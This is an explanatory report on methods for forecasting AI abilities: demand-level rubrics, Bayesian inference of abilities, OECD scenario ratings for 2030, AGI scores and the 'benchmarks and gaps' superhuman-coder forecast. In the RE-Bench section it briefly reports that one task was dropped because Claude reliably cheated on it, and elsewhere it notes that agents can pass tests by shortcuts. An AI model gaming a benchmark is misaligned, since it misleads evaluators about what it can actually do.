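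Each of the 18 scales has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above and gives three examples of each. One example is a well-known psychology test in which Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look requires realising that she still believes the marble is in the basket. The question may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

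The researchers wanted a level 4 in one ability to be about as demanding as a level 4 in another. For the knowledge scales, they matched the levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. Education statistics suggested that each level was about ten times rarer than the one below, so roughly one person in 100 could answer a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. They then applied this tenfold rule of thumb to the other scales.

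OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. So GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as their designers did, but other models may apply rubrics differently. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate more than 19,000 questions on a different set of 18 abilities. Rank correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81 for 16 of the abilities and were below 0.1 for the other two, which the researchers dropped.

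### Reading an ability level off a curve

To measure a system, Zhou and colleagues give it all the questions. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured, so that success likely depends on that ability. They calculate the success rate at each demand level, fit a logistic curve, and take the system's ability to be the level where the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions qualified for the natural-science scale, and its ability was 4.3.

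Unlike an average score, this figure hardly depends on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If the test repeated its 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level, and therefore its ability of 4.3, would not change. The researchers also obtained nearly identical profiles from a reduced set of questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small samples from benchmarks.

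The method works less well for the strongest systems. The best of the 15 models in the study still answered many level-5 questions correctly, so their 50% points could lie beyond the end of the scale. To make the fitted curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 6 therefore depends partly on that assumption. The researchers propose a second rubric that would divide the top category into levels 5 to 10. Until there are harder questions for those levels, the ability estimates will be least certain for the newest systems, which matter most to a forecaster.

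### Predicting success on new questions

The simplest way to predict whether a system will succeed at a task is to compare the system's ability profile with the task's demand profile. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

The researchers recommend a trained predictor for better accuracy. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. Each forest uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared this predictor with two that used the question's text. One was a random forest that took word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and the other was a small Llama model that they had trained further for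 the task.

They measured the predictors' accuracy in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The table gives AUROC first, then calibration error in percentage points. Both are averages weighted toward more accurate models.

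| What was new to the predictor | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| The whole task | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |
| The whole benchmark | 0.747 (3.7) | 0.480 (11.4) | 0.692 (12.1) |

On new questions from familiar tasks, the retrained Llama was as good as the demand-based predictor at ranking successes above failures, though its probabilities were less accurate. Training it also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while training the demand-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop once the ratings existed. The demand-based predictor had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predictor using word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. A model's average score can't rank questions, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

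An AUROC of 0.747 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single question. The low calibration error is more useful for estimating what share of a hundred similar tasks a system will complete, which is closer to the usual purpose of a capability forecast.

The ranking advantage was smallest for some of the strongest reasoning models. For GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand-based predictor scored 0.826 and the retrained Llama scored 0.740. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704, although the demand-based predictor's calibration error was still much lower (1.5 points against 9.5). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. If they are right, better questions should improve the method. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks consisted of written questions with answers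 that a computer could check, so the results don't show how well the method would predict success at running a project or negotiating with a supplier.

### Working backwards from failures

When a task requires several abilities, you can't tell from a single failure which one was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that must find a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may fail because it lacks object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight), because it forgets where the reward is, or because it can't navigate to it. If it fails this task but does well on others that test memory and navigation, it probably lacks object permanence.

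To make such inferences systematically, the researchers write down how an agent's abilities and a task's features combine to produce success, then use Bayes' rule to estimate the abilities from the agent's results. The method gives a range of plausible values for each ability, and the range is wide when the tests provide little evidence about that ability.

They first applied it to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated arena. From 69 tasks, they inferred each agent's navigation and visual ability. They held back a fifth of the tasks to test predictions. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the model predicted performance better than the agent's average success rate did.

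Nobody knew those agents' true abilities, so the researchers split into two teams for a second test. One team invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and the other tried to identify these from the agents' results on object-permanence tasks. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had a single weakness. It missed "fraudsters", agents without object permanence that used a trick such as going to the last place they had seen the reward. A forecaster could make the same mistake with an AI system that passes a test by using a shortcut, and would then expect it to succeed on tasks where the shortcut doesn't work.

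### When a task demands several abilities

Prunty and colleagues adapted this Bayesian method to language models and had to decide how several demands combine. In the four-ability example above, only two demands are above zero, and the system is two levels below one and three levels above the other. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the forecaster can average −2 and 3 to get 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success when $k$ is 1. If the weakest ability decides the result, the chance is 12%.

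Their formula covers both cases and everything in between:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\tau m_i}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is ability minus demand for the $i$-th of the $n$ abilities the task needs, and $\alpha$ shifts the chance of success up or down for all tasks. The logistic function turns $z$ into a probability. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the formula averages the $m_i$, and as $\tau$ grows, it approaches the weakest-ability rule. In the example, setting $\tau$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0 gives a 21% chance of success.

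To choose $\tau$, the researchers simulated 20 agents with known abilities and checked how well the method recovered them. For the worst-recovered ability, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.61 with averaging, 0.76 with $\tau$ = 1 and 0.72 with $\tau$ = 2, so they chose 1. But they used the same rule to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the method can recover abilities if tasks follow that rule. They left testing whether real tasks follow it to future work. A forecaster choosing between 62% and 12% needs evidence from the task itself about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

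The simulations also exposed a problem with comparing systems. Raising all of a system's abilities by one level and lowering $\alpha$ by one leaves every prediction unchanged. When the researchers estimated a separate $\alpha$ for each agent, they recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92, but not the overall level of ability (0.12). Using the same $\alpha$ for all agents raised the correlation for overall ability to 0.98. Tracking AI abilities over the years with this method would therefore require keeping $\alpha$ fixed, or part of the apparent progress could come from a change in $\alpha$.

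### Profiles of current systems and jobs

Prunty and colleagues then profiled three Google models and three OpenAI models. They merged the 16 remaining abilities into eight, because many questions demanded several of them together. All six models had similar patterns. They were strongest in semantic memory (knowledge of facts), social cognition and language, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how actions work, and object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level, and its largest lead was in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next model scored 2.37. The three OpenAI models were small versions, so the results don't show how the two companies' best models compare.

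The differences between abilities may be smaller than they look. Across the six models, the average level was 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence, but success rates on the questions needing them were 59% and 46%. Since 99% of the questions needed semantic memory, much of the contrast depends on how the estimation method attributes failures on questions that need several abilities. The 5.59 is also above the highest demand in the test, which had no level-5 questions.

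To compare the systems with jobs, the researchers surveyed 410 employees. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it relied on most. The researchers scored an AI system's suitability for an activity by averaging the system's ability levels, weighted by those points. Rating real work with the same rubrics would have been ideal, but they lacked suitable examples for most roles.

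Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities in the survey, and the ranking of the other systems changed little from one to the next. The same few abilities, including planning, memory and language, had a lot of weight in most activities, so a system that was strong in those did well in every activity. This result is little help in forecasting which activities AI will master first.

The deeper problem is that the points reflect how important each ability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. Quantitative reasoning might get most of the points for both adding up a restaurant bill and auditing a bank, but the audit requires far more of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe suitability as a way to compare systems and choose which to try, not as a probability of success. To get a probability, someone would have to collect examples of the actual work and rate their demands.

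### Do human abilities fit AI systems?

Both sets of scales draw on research into human abilities, but the researchers disagree on which of those abilities make sense for machines. Zhou and colleagues describe working memory as not very informative about AI systems. Prunty and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, include it among their core abilities, and the employees they surveyed gave it a lot of weight.

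People and machines may also do the same work in different ways. A programmer relies on planning and practised skills, whereas an AI system may succeed by recognising patterns from its training data. Additional software can also make up for a missing ability. Prunty and colleagues note that a background program that tracks objects can substitute for object permanence. They tested models without such software, so companies may get better results from the complete systems they use.

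The best evidence that human categories are useful is that they helped Zhou and colleagues predict results on unfamiliar benchmarks. That doesn't show that AI systems have 18 separate abilities matching the scales. Six of the scales, chosen for their usefulness in prediction, worked about as well as all 18. The scales' names therefore deserve less trust than the predictions made with them. For example, a high score for modelling other minds means that a system answers certain questions correctly, but it may do so without reasoning about beliefs as a person would.

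### Demands the scales leave out

The prediction can be badly wrong if a task depends on something the scales don't cover. Suppose a system is two levels above a task's highest listed demand, which gives an 88% chance of success when $k$ is 1. If the task also needs an unlisted ability in which the system is two levels short, and success depends only on the weakest ability, the true chance is 12%.

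An omission can also distort the estimates of the abilities that are included. One of the simulated agents in the study by Burden and colleagues had object permanence only in tasks involving cups. The team analysing its results hadn't included the type of task in its model, so it wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared only in the other tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents that the first team had built only from features in the model.

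Zhou and colleagues leave out navigation and anything that involves images or robots, and their benchmarks contain few tasks in which a system has to act over many steps. One of the two abilities that Prunty and colleagues dropped was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. They dropped it because the raters disagreed, so its absence doesn't mean that it matters little at work. A bookkeeper, for example, needs it to ask a supplier again next week for a missing invoice.

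Other failures have little to do with ability. A system might be able to finish a task but give up early, or guess when it should ask a question. Prunty and colleagues suggest measuring tendencies such as persistence and risk tolerance alongside abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) is about how to measure them. Until good measures exist, a forecaster can check a current system's profile by giving the system some of the real tasks. If it often fails where the profile predicts success, the profile probably omits something important.

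### From a new task to a future system

All these methods predict how an existing system will do on new tasks. Forecasting how a future system will do also requires predicting its ability levels, and the accuracy figures above don't measure how accurately that can be done. Zhou and colleagues withheld tasks and benchmarks from their predictor but trained it on each model's own results, which isn't possible for a model that doesn't exist yet.

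A forecaster can still use the simple formula, because it needs only an ability level, a demand level and $k$. Suppose the demand is 5 and the best system's ability is 4, rising by half a level a year (an invented rate). With $k$ at 1, the chance of success goes from 27% now to 50% in two years and 73% in four. It reaches 90% after about 6.4 years, when ability is 2.2 levels above demand. With $k$ at 2, it would reach 90% after 4.2 years. If ability rose half as fast, both times would double. The forecaster must also assume that $k$ will stay the same for future systems.

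Abilities may also improve at different rates. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length brought large gains in logical and quantitative reasoning and in identifying relevant information, even in some fairly small models. Modelling other minds also improved, but only about 300 questions tested it. Greater size alone brought little improvement between the two largest models in each of two families. A forecast of every ability based on model size would have missed the gains from training models to reason. For a task whose hardest demand is logical reasoning, that mistake could make the forecast years too late, even with a perfect description of the task.

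## Forecasting each ability separately

If abilities improve at different rates, a forecaster may want a separate forecast for each one. The forecaster can choose a level, such as an average person's performance, and estimate when AI will reach it, or choose a year and estimate the level AI will have reached by then. Either method produces a list of forecasts, and the forecaster still has to work out what they imply for a whole job.

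### McKinsey's dates

*A Future That Works* (2017), by the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, divided the abilities people use at work into 18, including creativity and understanding natural language, and estimated when technology would match human performance in each. McKinsey revised the estimates in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The earliest date for matching the median person at understanding natural language moved from 2027 to 2023, and several other dates moved by decades.

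Both sets of dates are one consultancy's estimates, so the revision doesn't show that the new dates are right. But one new technology, the large language model, changed the outlook for several abilities at once, even though each had its own date. This suggests that 18 such forecasts are far from independent, because whatever makes one date wrong will probably make others wrong in the same direction.

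### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates abilities using nine indicators, each with five levels. The indicators are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking (which includes knowing what one doesn't know); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 is the full human ability.

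According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. For each ability, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly and reliably. They relied on tests where good ones existed and on their own judgement elsewhere, especially for social interaction and creativity. They finalised the ratings in November 2024, giving a 3 to language, creativity, vision, and "knowledge, learning and memory", and a 2 to the other five abilities.

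A forecaster needs to read the level descriptions before using these numbers. On the OECD's problem-solving scale, a system at level 2 solves problems described in a field's usual technical terms. At level 3 it can start from a description in everyday language, and at level 4 it must recognise problems for itself in a complex social setting. A system could therefore win a mathematics competition and stay at level 2, because the organisers have already stated the problems precisely.

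One level can also cover very different systems. The experts put both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A step from 2 to 3 in vision need not be as large as the same step in language, so averaging the nine levels would make little sense.

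### Levels in four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses the indicators to describe AI in 2030 under four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Each scenario has a level for every indicator, and the table shows six of the nine indicators. In the stalled scenario, every level stays where it was in late 2024.

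| Indicator | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Some indicators are more useful than others for judging which scenario is coming true. Language reaches level 4 whether progress slows or continues, so reaching that level would do little to distinguish those two scenarios. Level 4 in knowledge, learning and memory would be better evidence, since it appears only if progress continues or accelerates. In the scenario where progress continues, systems can learn on the job to some extent by combining very long inputs, databases of key facts and regular automatic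 retraining.

Hobbs and colleagues call the levels hypothetical and assign no probabilities to the scenarios, so readers have to supply their own to get a forecast from the table. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the scenarios of slower or continued progress, though all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The experts expected faster gains in mathematics, programming and digital assistance than in robotics, creativity and long-term planning.

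The stalled scenario also starts from old ratings. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as one in which the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, but its levels come from the November 2024 ratings. By October 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence, AI had reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and companies had released many new reasoning models. Some of the rise the table shows between now and 2030 may therefore already have happened. The OECD planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, and a forecaster should start from the newest ones available.

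Each scenario also comes with time horizons, which Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated from METR's study of different domains. Their 50% horizon for software in mid-2030 is 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows and 24 days if it continues. For controlling a simulated robot arm, the figures are 3 minutes, 1 hour and 2 days. (The figures need checking before use. For scientific reasoning, the horizon is over a month if progress slows but only one month if it continues, which looks like a mistake.)

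The software figure for a stall was out of date almost immediately. METR's measured horizon had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the paper appeared. Later models may also have passed two days, if reports that they finish tasks as long as a working week are right. This is strong evidence against a stall in software, but it has little bearing on robot arms. Because the figures are separate, a forecaster can drop the stall scenario for software and keep it for robotics.

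### The UK government's version

An annex to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three capability trajectories in prose, without ratings. They closely match the OECD's slowing, continuing and accelerating scenarios. If progress slows, AI in 2030 does well-defined work that would take a person days, and robots stay mostly in controlled settings such as factories. If progress continues, AI under high-level human direction does digital work that would take a person about a month or longer, and robots manage some tasks outside industrial settings.

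The UK annex has no trajectory in which progress stops. The office expects capabilities to keep rising, and argues that even after a sharp slowdown, companies could get more from AI by building it into products more effectively. The annex's slow trajectory is also more advanced in places, with AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and writes nearly all code. Hobbs and colleagues describe a useful assistant with researcher-level reasoning in fields such as mathematics. The UK scenarios came out four months later, so the difference may partly reflect what AI could do by then.

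The agreement between the two documents is weak evidence that either description is right, because the two expert groups may not have reached their conclusions separately. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the external experts whom the Government Office for Science thanks for advice or peer review, and the two documents describe robots under accelerating progress in almost identical words. The UK office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is.

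### A score for general intelligence

Some researchers use a list of abilities to measure how close AI is to a single target. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research into which mental test results correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

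Each ability has smaller parts. Reasoning, for example, consists of deduction (2%), induction (4%), theory of mind (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7% out of a possible 10%. The full scores were as follows.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
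|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, and at that pace it would reach 100% in early 2029. But scores for long-term memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change, so extending their trends never brings any of them to 10%. Reading, writing and mathematics contributed a third of the rise and have no points left to gain. To defend the 2029 date, a forecaster would have to explain why the three flat abilities will start to improve.

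If two models score the same on an ability, that is weak evidence that the ability will not improve. Erdil makes a similar argument about tasks on which AI scores near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The scores show which abilities are missing, but forecasting when AI will gain each one requires other information, such as evidence about research on that problem.

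The zero for memory storage also depends on how the researchers define the ability. In a typical test, a system must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before. Companies work around this weakness by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds hide the weakness, and that long inputs are too costly and unreliable for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

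For a forecast about a job, a workaround that gets the work done should count. The objection is then a factual claim about the limits of workarounds. Reports of AI finishing week-long tasks don't settle it, because a week is how long the task would take a person. A better test would be to give a system a month of a bookkeeper's correspondence in daily instalments and see whether it still applied the corrections from the first week.

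How finely the forecaster divides abilities also affects the results. The OECD experts gave AI systems a single score of 3 out of 5 for knowledge, learning and memory, although the systems were excellent at retrieving information and largely unable to keep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues rated memory storage separately, and the systems scored zero there because of the same weakness.

Even abilities with the same name may differ between tests. GPT-5 received full marks for planning on tasks such as fitting three cities into a 14-day trip. But when Prunty and colleagues profiled six models using other questions, planning was among the models' weakest abilities. It helps to read the test questions before using a score in a forecast.

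### Averages and weak abilities

The 57% total is an ordinary average of the ten ability scores, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited by its lack of long-term memory. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He turns each ability into a score $s_i$ from 0 to 100 and combines the $n$ scores with a generalised mean:

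$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$-th root, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. If one ability scores 40 and another scores 90, the three means are 65, 60 and 55. If the scores are 1 and 129, the ordinary average would still be 65, but the geometric mean would be about 11. (A score of 129 is impossible on this scale, but it makes the arithmetic easy to see.)

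Fourati's headline figure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. It falls to 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His calculation uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the table.

A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, equivalent to 0.0001% in his results. This floor greatly affects the mean. The next table shows the GPT-5 figures recalculated from the ten published scores, first with his floor, then with a floor of 1%, and finally with memory storage raised to 30%, an improvement that Fourati also simulates.

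| Way of combining the scores | Storage at 0.0001% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Fourati's combined figure | 23 | 36 | 54 |

Moving storage from 0.0001% to 1% would make no practical difference to a user, but it would add 13 points to the strict total, compared with the 17 added by the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The strict total is hard to interpret while any ability is near zero, because so much of it depends on a number that nobody has measured.

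The last column is more useful. Raising storage to 30% adds only three points to the ordinary average but more than doubles the combined figure. If Fourati is right that a general system needs every ability, a forecaster should spend most of their time on the date for memory storage. The combined figure would also stay low for years and then rise quickly once developers fixed the last serious weakness, so it would be hard to predict from its past values.

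Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scores 24% on his measure, which is closer than its ordinary average to the 10% and 18% it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scores 7%, close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit, and an easier set of puzzles would have given scores closer to the ordinary average.

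As with the tasks in a job, how much a weak ability should count against a system depends on whether people will make up for it or the system must work alone.

### When abilities depend on one another

Separate forecasts can mislead if the forecaster treats the abilities as unrelated. Abilities often improve together because of a shared cause, such as more computing power or a new training method. Large language models, for example, led McKinsey to move several of its forecast dates earlier. One ability may also depend on another. A system that can't remember earlier conversations will have trouble maintaining a working relationship, however well it reads emotions.

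The OECD scenarios show how much shared causes can affect the chance that several abilities advance together. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to stalled progress, 40% to slower progress, 40% to continued progress and 10% to accelerating progress. Problem solving, metacognition and memory all reach level 4 in the continued and accelerating scenarios, and none does in the other two. Each therefore has a 50% chance of reaching level 4, and the chance that all three do is also 50%. Multiplying their chances as if they were independent would give 12.5%.

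The abilities are unlikely to advance at the same rate, and Hobbs and colleagues add variants in which they advance unevenly. In one, called "Forgetful AI", progress continues but memory stays at level 3. They also lower problem solving from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2, reasoning that both rely on memory. Creativity and metacognition stay at 4. Another variant holds back only vision and the two physical indicators. These are judgements about which abilities depend on which others, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it.

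Research on people can suggest which links between abilities to look for in AI, but evidence for those links has to come from AI systems. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Fourati takes as a reason to expect AI abilities to depend on one another too. But GPT-5 scored 100% in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

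Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to record these links in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Experts name milestones on the way to some major development in AI, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would help bring about. They build the map together, so they have to discuss any arrows they disagree about. Milestones with many arrows leading out are the "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Reaching one is an early sign that several other advances may follow. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with progress towards high-level machine intelligence and with harmful effects of language models.

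A forecaster can use a map like this to decide which dates to change when something unexpected happens. Suppose the forecaster expects durable memory in 2032, AI that can manage a client relationship in 2033 and AI that can run a month-long project in 2034. If the map has arrows from memory to the other two, and memory arrives in 2028, the forecaster has a reason to move them to about 2029 and 2030. The date for a skill with no link to memory, such as folding laundry, need not change. The forecaster can also use the map to find contradictions, such as expecting month-long projects in 2030 and memory in 2032 when memory is a strict requirement for the projects.

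The map doesn't give dates, though, or the time between milestones. In the example, the one-year and two-year delays are guesses that need their own evidence. The arrows are also judgements about how developers will reach each milestone, and developers may find another way. If long inputs and searchable notes are enough for a month-long project, AI could run one before it has durable memory, and a forecaster watching only for the memory breakthrough would miss the change.

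## Estimating the gaps between a benchmark and the real job

AI systems often reach the top of a benchmark well before they can do the job it imitates. A forecaster can account for that delay by predicting when AI will saturate the benchmark, listing what else the job requires, and estimating how long developers will need to close each gap. The best-known example is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch and called the method "benchmarks and gaps". They published their numbers and code, so critics could examine both.

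### The superhuman coder

The forecast is for when the leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder" internally, assuming no catastrophe, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown. A company has a superhuman coder when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run.

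A system that matched the best engineer at the same speed and cost would still fall short of this target, by about seven months of progress in Lifland's estimate.

### Dating the benchmark

RE-Bench is METR's set of realistic AI research tasks, such as making code run faster. A program scores each result on a continuous scale, where a reference solution gets 1. The median human attempt scored 0.66 after eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading system in early 2025, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that a system could pass by luck and another on which Claude reliably cheated.

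The forecasters defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve, and fitted a logistic curve to the record scores so far. The curve reached 1.5 during 2026. Each forecaster then chose a range by judgement. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that saturation would come between September 2025 and January 2031, while Jurkovic's range ran only from August 2025 to November 2026.

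### Listing and measuring the gaps

An AI system that saturated RE-Bench could still be far from replacing an engineer. The benchmark's tasks involve a few hundred lines of code, and the system can check its score at any time. Engineers at AI companies may spend weeks on a project in a huge codebase, with only a vague description of the goal. Lifland and Jurkovic listed six such gaps and added a seventh entry for anything they had missed. The table shows each forecaster's median estimate, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

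| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long software projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Do this in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without the tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
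| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else the target requires | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The forecasters had useful data for time horizons and for falling costs, but relied mostly on judgement for the rest. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that a system would lose 1 to 18 months of progress if it couldn't make several attempts and check its scores. He thought this covered only 5–50% of the difficulty of a truly vague task, so he multiplied by 2 to 20. (He wrote 10, but 20 reproduces his result.) He then kept only 10–50% of the total, because a system that had passed the earlier milestones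 would already have overcome much of the difficulty.

The result was a median of 6 months and an 80% range from 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution for gaps like this one, which allows for a small chance of a very long delay. The average delay is therefore about 21 months. A reader who sees only the medians will underestimate how late a superhuman coder could arrive under this forecast.

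### From months of progress to a date

If AI speeds up AI research, developers will need less than 42.5 calendar months to make 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the pace would rise exponentially with the share of the total gap that developers had closed. The calendar time $T$ is then

$$T = G\,\frac{1/v_0 - 1/v_1}{\ln(v_1/v_0)}$$

where $G$ is the total gap, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the pace at the start and the end, relative to 2024. They attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more computing power. In Lifland's median estimate, a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, so $v_1$ is half of 8.5 plus one half, or 4.75. At RE-Bench saturation, algorithms would be improving about 17% faster than in 2024, which makes $v_0$ about 1.09. With these values, 42.5 months of progress take about 20 calendar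 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic ran a simulation many times, drawing each quantity from its range. They made the gaps positively correlated because if one is harder to close than expected, the others probably will be too. They also assumed that growth in computing power would slow from 2029, and subtracted a few weeks or months because companies have better models internally than they have released. The table gives the medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

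| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjusting for factors outside the model | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

A month later, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research made the largest difference, about eight months.

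### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's model date was four years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's. Dan Schwarz, one of the company's forecasters, compares FutureSearch's estimates with the average of the other two and attributes most of the difference to four gaps.

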